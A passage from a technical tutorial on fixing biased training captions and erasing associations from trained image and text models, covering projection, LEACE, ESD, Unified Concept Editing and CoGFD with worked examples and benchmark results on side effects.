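where the base value comes from the captioner before any correction. Suppose it uses gender words for 40% of the unclear pictures and 95% of the clear ones, which gives a CBR of 0.40. After an instruction not to guess, the shares fall to 10% and 75%, and the CBR to 0.22. The instruction has helped overall, but a fifth of the clear pictures have lost correct information. If most of those show men, the new captions mark women more often, so the developer should also report both shares by gender.

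*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) proposes a measure of whether a captioning model strengthens the associations in its training data. Unlike LIC, it indicates where the increase comes from. A developer could use it to choose between captioners that make equally few errors.

After these checks, the developer trains two small models on the same pictures, one with the old captions and one with the new, as Brack and colleagues did. Both should start from the same weights, and repeating the training with a different random order shows how much the results vary by chance. An association test can show whether the text encoder still links the concepts.

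The test prompts should include the bare word. If half the old captions stay, the share of "nurse" pictures that show costumes should fall from about 20.6% to 11.5%. With 300 pictures from each model, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so a drop of this size should be detectable. "Nurse costume" should still produce costumes, and a rare name such as "western kingbird" should still produce the right bird. The developer should run every prompt with automatic prompt expansion on and off, because a language model that adds "young woman" to "nurse" can undo the effect of the new captions.

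## Erasing an association from a trained model

New captions only help models trained on them. Someone who has a model that draws nurses in costumes may lack the money to retrain it, or may have downloaded it without its training pictures. Their remaining option is to edit the model itself, changing either the vectors it computes or the weights that compute them. An edit can take less than a minute, but it usually changes other concepts too.

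### Removing a direction

Suppose that one direction in CLIP's vector space represents costumes. A developer can estimate it by averaging the vectors of captions about costumes, subtracting the average for other captions, and scaling the result to a length of 1. If *u* is this direction, the simplest erasure replaces every vector *x* with

$$(I - uu^{\top})x = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and *u · x* is the length of *x* along *u*. After the subtraction, every vector is perpendicular to the costume direction.

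Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional space, that the costumes direction *u* is (1, 0) and that "uniform", a concept the developer wants to keep, is at (0.6, 0.8). Erasing *u* leaves "uniform" at (0, 0.8), which reduces its squared length from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. In general, the fraction of squared length a concept loses is the square of its cosine with *u*, so erasure removes more of the concepts that are more entangled with costumes. A concept at right angles to *u* loses nothing, while one with a cosine of 0.9 loses 81%.

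Some of the loss may be intended. If the vector for "nurse" points partly towards costumes only because of the shops' captions, the edit is meant to remove that part. But projection also removes the real overlap between uniforms and costumes, which are both clothes for a role. The developer of a search engine can limit the damage by editing only the vectors of queries that contain "nurse".

### What LEACE guarantees

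Plain projection changes vectors more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that hides a concept from every linear classifier, meaning any program that decides from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. The paper proves that such classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average vector. For costumes, the average for captions about costumes would have to equal the average for all the others. The formula is

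$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where *μ* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that varies with the label "costume", and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply vectors by a matrix and add a constant, this one has the smallest average squared change.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.6, and that only the first coordinate's average differs between costume captions and the rest. LEACE then replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, which for "uniform" is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The vector becomes (0.48, 0.8) and loses 13% of its squared length instead of 36%. But LEACE minimises only the average change, and a vector at (0, 0.8), which had no costume component,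 also moves to (0.48, 0.8).

The paper tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had recognised women and men at different rates within the same profession, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158.

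A likely reason is that the guarantee applies to everyone together and not to each profession separately, a limit that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines. Suppose 16% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 4% of the men are. A score that gave every nurse 1 and everyone else 0 would average 0.16 for women and 0.04 for men. LEACE makes the average of every such score the same for women and men, so it has to damage this one, even though the score contains no prejudice. A newer method, SPLINCE, gives the same guarantee while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label for the main task, here the profession.

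*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages also don't prevent a search engine from ranking one group higher. If three women score 0, 0 and 3 and three men score 1, 1 and 1, both groups average 1, but a man outscores a woman in six of the nine possible pairs. Anyone who uses LEACE on a search engine should therefore check the rankings too.

In a network with many layers, the developer may have to erase the concept at every layer. *LEACE* did this in the language model LLaMA 7B for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, which the model uses constantly. The prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates and makes a larger edit raised the error to 3.24.

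### A concept, a word's link or a combination

The developer of an image generator first has to decide on the goal of the edit. Three goals are easy to confuse because achieving any of them would stop the prompt "nurse" from producing a costume, but they have different effects on other prompts.

| Goal | "nurse" | "nurse costume" | "pirate costume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the concept of a costume | Hospital nurse | No costume | No costume |
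| Delete the link from "nurse" to costumes | Hospital nurse | Nurse costume | Pirate costume |
| Prevent nurses and costumes from appearing together | Hospital nurse | A nurse or a costume, not both | Pirate costume |

A costume shop would want to delete only the association between two concepts, so that the model could still combine them on request. Preventing the combination altogether suits concepts that are acceptable separately but not together, such as children and adult content.

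Published results don't always show which goal a method achieved. In *EMMA*, a benchmark of erasure methods, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) point out that many methods focus on the link between a concept and its name. They measured removal of the link and removal of the concept separately, and found that most methods removed the link more completely. That might be the right result for "nurse", but it would be a failure for someone trying to keep violent images out of a generator.

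### Training a model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the name of the concept and no new pictures. The developer makes a copy of the model, keeps the original unchanged, and trains the copy so that its noise prediction matches this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

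The weights of the copy are *θ*, and those of the original are *θ\**. As in ordinary training, *x_t* is the noisy picture, *t* its noise level and *c* the text, which here names the concept. A prediction without *c* uses no prompt. The bracket is the difference that naming the concept makes to the original model's prediction, and *η* sets how strongly the training reverses it.

For example, suppose the original model predicts 0.5 at one point in the picture without a prompt and 0.7 with the prompt "costume". With *η* = 1, the copy's target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The copy therefore learns to move away from costumes when prompted with "costume", by as much as the original moved towards them.

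The effect of erasure depends on which weights the developer trains. The version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture, so it is closer to deleting a word's link to a concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x removed it mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u changes the other layers and is closer to deleting the concept itself, since it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in the style of other artists.

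Neither version suits an ambiguous word. ESD-x would weaken everything "nurse" brings up, including the hospital nurse. Erasing "nurse costume" instead could push the model away from both nurses and costumes, because the bracketed term contains the effect of the whole phrase.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested ESD-u by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures that should have shown it, down from 78.2%. Accuracy for the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" lowered it the most, to 49.4%. Churches were the hardest to remove, and in some pictures the model dropped the cross but still drew the building.

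ESD-u removed nudity more effectively than filtering the training data did. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, which was trained on filtered pictures, and 134 from version 1.4 edited with ESD-u. Training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, while the edit took 1,000 training steps with one picture each. The two versions of Stable Diffusion also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

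A stronger edit removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. With *η* = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. With *η* = 10, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. As *CRCE* (2025) notes, the method does not account for related concepts, so its training target includes nothing to preserve them.

### Changing the default for a word

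Three of the same researchers took part in a later project that does include such protection. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn each word's vector into a key and a value. Keys affect where in the picture a word has influence, and values determine what it contributes there. For one such matrix, the method finds new weights *W* that minimise

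$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

*E* is the set of concepts to edit, and *P* the set to preserve. Each *c* is the text vector of a concept, *W_old* is the original matrix, and *v_i\** is the output that the developer wants for concept *i*. The first sum is small if the edited concepts give the desired outputs, and the second if the preserved ones give the same outputs as before. The best *W* has an exact formula:

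$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the exponent −1 denotes the inverse of a matrix. Because the computer only has to evaluate this formula, an edit takes less than a minute.

The method protects only the concepts on the list. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the original matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and the developer edits costumes at (1, 0) to give (0, 0) while preserving "uniform" at (0.6, 0.8). Solving for *W* gives a matrix that does both exactly, but it also sends (0, 1), a concept unrelated to costumes, to (0.75, 1). In practice, the method adds weak preservation terms along every axis, which limit such shifts but don't rule them out.

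The target *v\** determines what kind of edit this is. To erase an artist's style, the developer sets it to the output for a general word such as "art". To change a default, the developer keeps the concept and adds a measured amount of each attribute:

$$v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\, c_i + \sum_k \alpha_k\, W_{\text{old}}\, a_k$$

The sum runs over the attributes, numbered by *k*. For "doctor", *c_i* is the vector for the word, and *a₁* and *a₂* are the vectors for "male" and "female". The numbers *α₁* and *α₂* set how much of each to add. The software generates pictures of doctors, uses CLIP to count the men and women, adjusts *α₁* and *α₂*, and repeats until the split is close to the target. It then adds "doctor" to the list of preserved concepts, so that editing "teacher" won't undo the change. The model can still draw doctors of either gender, and the edit should only affect prompts that don't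 mention gender.

The researchers report how far each occupation was from an even split, as a fraction of 50%. For "doctor", this fell from 0.78 to 0.20. If most of the doctors were men both before and after editing, their share fell from 89% to 60%. The average over 35 occupations fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or from about 34 percentage points to 11. TIME, an earlier editing method, reached 0.44, or 0.31 with the preservation terms added.

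CLIP guided these edits and also scored the results, so any errors it makes about gender would affect both. The researchers edited race as well, but showed only example images because they considered automatic labels too unreliable. The evidence for changing a default is therefore much stronger for gender than for race.

Defaults also depend on combinations of words. In the original model, "person" produced 50% men, while "successful person" produced 88%. An edit that balances "doctor" may therefore leave "successful doctor" mostly male.

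A developer could apply the formula to "nurse" by setting its target to the output for "hospital nurse" and adding "nurse costume" to the preserved concepts. Gandikota and colleagues didn't test words with two senses, which are likely to pose a problem. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so "nurse" has the same vector in "a nurse" and "a nurse costume". Any edit to that vector's output affects both prompts, which differ only in the vectors that come later.

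### Side effects on other objects

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how six erasure methods affect the rest of a model. They wrote prompts for 79 everyday objects using every combination of size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". With three options for each attribute, or none, this gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt with every model, then used CLIP and three question-answering models to check what the pictures showed.

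For related concepts, the share of pictures that still showed an object the edit should have spared fell from about 92% in the original Stable Diffusion to between 53% and 68%, depending on the erasure method and the model used to check the pictures. Unified Concept Editing did best. The damage was worse for prompts closer to the erased concept. In one example, none of the models edited to erase "blue couch" could draw a blue chair.

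The second measure was attribute leakage, in which one object takes on a description meant for another. The prompts paired an erased object that had an attribute with an object to be kept, such as a wooden bench and a bird. If the bench disappeared and the bird turned out wooden, the attribute had leaked. Measured with CLIP, this happened in 35% of pictures from the original model, 52% after Unified Concept Editing, and 61% with the worst method. The increases of 17.13% to 26.08% given in the summary are percentage points, so leakage rose by roughly half to three quarters in relative terms.

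CLIP often confuses which object an attribute belongs to, so its count alone would be weak evidence, but the three question-answering models gave similar figures, which makes the increase more credible. Leakage matters for labelling conventions because captions attach many attributes to people. If a developer erased "nurse costume", a prompt for a short white nurse costume beside a doctor might produce a doctor in a short white dress.

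### How much neighbouring concepts suffer

*Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) examined different kinds of neighbour. Some resembled the erased object, as a tiger resembles a cat. Others were often paired with it, such as "moon" when "sun" was erased. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested object.

| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Other half of a pair |
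|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24.5% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The first column covers the visually similar group, where a low figure means the erasure worked. Unified Concept Editing preserved neighbouring concepts best but left the most of the erased object. Receler removed the most but did the most damage to paired concepts. Pairs resemble the associations that web captions create, since "sun" and "moon" look different but often appear in the same phrase. CLIP may have the same associations and confuse the paired concepts, so human raters would be a useful check.

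Wei and colleagues compared how erasing a concept affects similar concepts and random ones, across objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content. The original model drew both similar and random objects correctly in about 94% of pictures. After the erasure method MACE removed an object, accuracy fell to 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones, so a test on random objects alone would have missed most of the damage. In one example, removing "bicycle" made the model worse at drawing a motorbike.

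Estimates of the damage differ. Wei and colleagues used the same 79 objects as Saha and colleagues, and both tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. For Unified Concept Editing, Wei and colleagues found accuracy of 93.4% for random objects and 86.0% for similar ones, while Saha and colleagues found 65–68% for everything outside the erased concept. One difference is that Wei and colleagues used plain object names, while most of Saha and colleagues' prompts added attributes. The unedited model handled those longer prompts well, so the edits may have weakened its ability to combine descriptions. Different settings could also explain part of the gap. Developers can't rely on either figure without testing prompts like those their users will write.

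Erasure can also change who appears in pictures. Wei and colleagues measured whether pictures for prompts such as "a person" look more like those for men or for women. After ESD erased an object, the difference in CLIP similarity towards men rose from 0.005 to 0.014. They write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores for Black and Asian people show no increase. The gender change is small, and the main results are reported without a margin of error.

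Newer methods try to protect neighbouring concepts directly. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) edits only the region where the unwanted concept appears, and also protects similar concepts because limiting the region isn't enough to preserve them. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues against replacing every erased concept with the same generic one. A developer removing costumes may do less damage by replacing them with something chosen for the prompt, such as a hospital uniform, than by using an empty prompt.

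### Preventing a combination

Removing a single direction is a poor way to keep two concepts apart. Suppose a model represents "nurse" as (1, 0), "costume" as (0, 1), and a nurse in a costume as their sum. The unit vector in the direction of the sum is about (0.71, 0.71). Projecting out that direction removes the combination, but it also changes "nurse" to (0.5, −0.5) and "costume" to (−0.5, 0.5), so each concept loses half its squared length.

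*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie et al., 2025) introduces CoGFD, a method for erasing unwanted themes that arise when harmless concepts are combined. Different combinations can produce the same theme, so a language model first draws up a graph of combinations that share it. For nurses in costumes, the graph might also include "medical fancy dress". The method then trains the generator to separate the visual features that appear when the concepts occur together.

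According to eval-learn's *CoGFD*, a documentation page for software that includes the method, training minimises

$$L = \lambda_{\text{erase}} L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_{\text{preserve}} L_{\text{preserve}} + \lambda_{\text{decouple}} L_{\text{decouple}}$$

The first term changes the model's response to prompts for the combination, the second protects the individual concepts, and the third separates their shared features. Each *λ* weights its term. Only the cross-attention layers change. The page gives the example of nudity, which it treats as a combination of "person" and "unclothed". Erasing only the combination lets the model still generate clothed people, whereas erasing "person" would make it useless for most purposes.

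Nie et al. report that CoGFD outperformed earlier methods at removing combinations of concepts while preserving the individual concepts. None of the three benchmarks discussed here tested it, so there is less evidence about its side effects than about those of ESD or Unified Concept Editing. It would also be unsuitable for a costume shop, because it would remove the nurse costumes that customers ask for.

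### Choosing an edit

Unified Concept Editing is a good starting point for a developer who wants to change what "nurse" produces by default but keep costumes available. ESD-u is a better fit if the generator should never draw a concept, because it changes more than the response to a name. ESD-x suits a name that refers to one thing, such as an artist's. CoGFD is meant for erasing a combination of concepts while keeping each one available separately. LEACE suits a developer who wants to remove a concept from all the vectors that a classifier or search engine uses.

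The developer can check whether the edit worked by generating pictures for "nurse", "nurse costume" and "pirate costume" before and after it, with the same starting noise. The test should also include related terms such as "surgeon" and "uniform", descriptions with several attributes, and prompts such as "a person" that might reveal a change in who appears. If a single edit leaves too much of an object, removing its variants one at a time may help. In Saha and colleagues' test with 63 descriptions of a couch, this worked better than removing them all at once.

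People can often recover erased concepts, so a developer shouldn't rely on erasure alone to prevent harmful pictures. An edit also applies to only one model. A new generator trained on the same pairs will probably learn the costume association again unless the developer repairs the captions.
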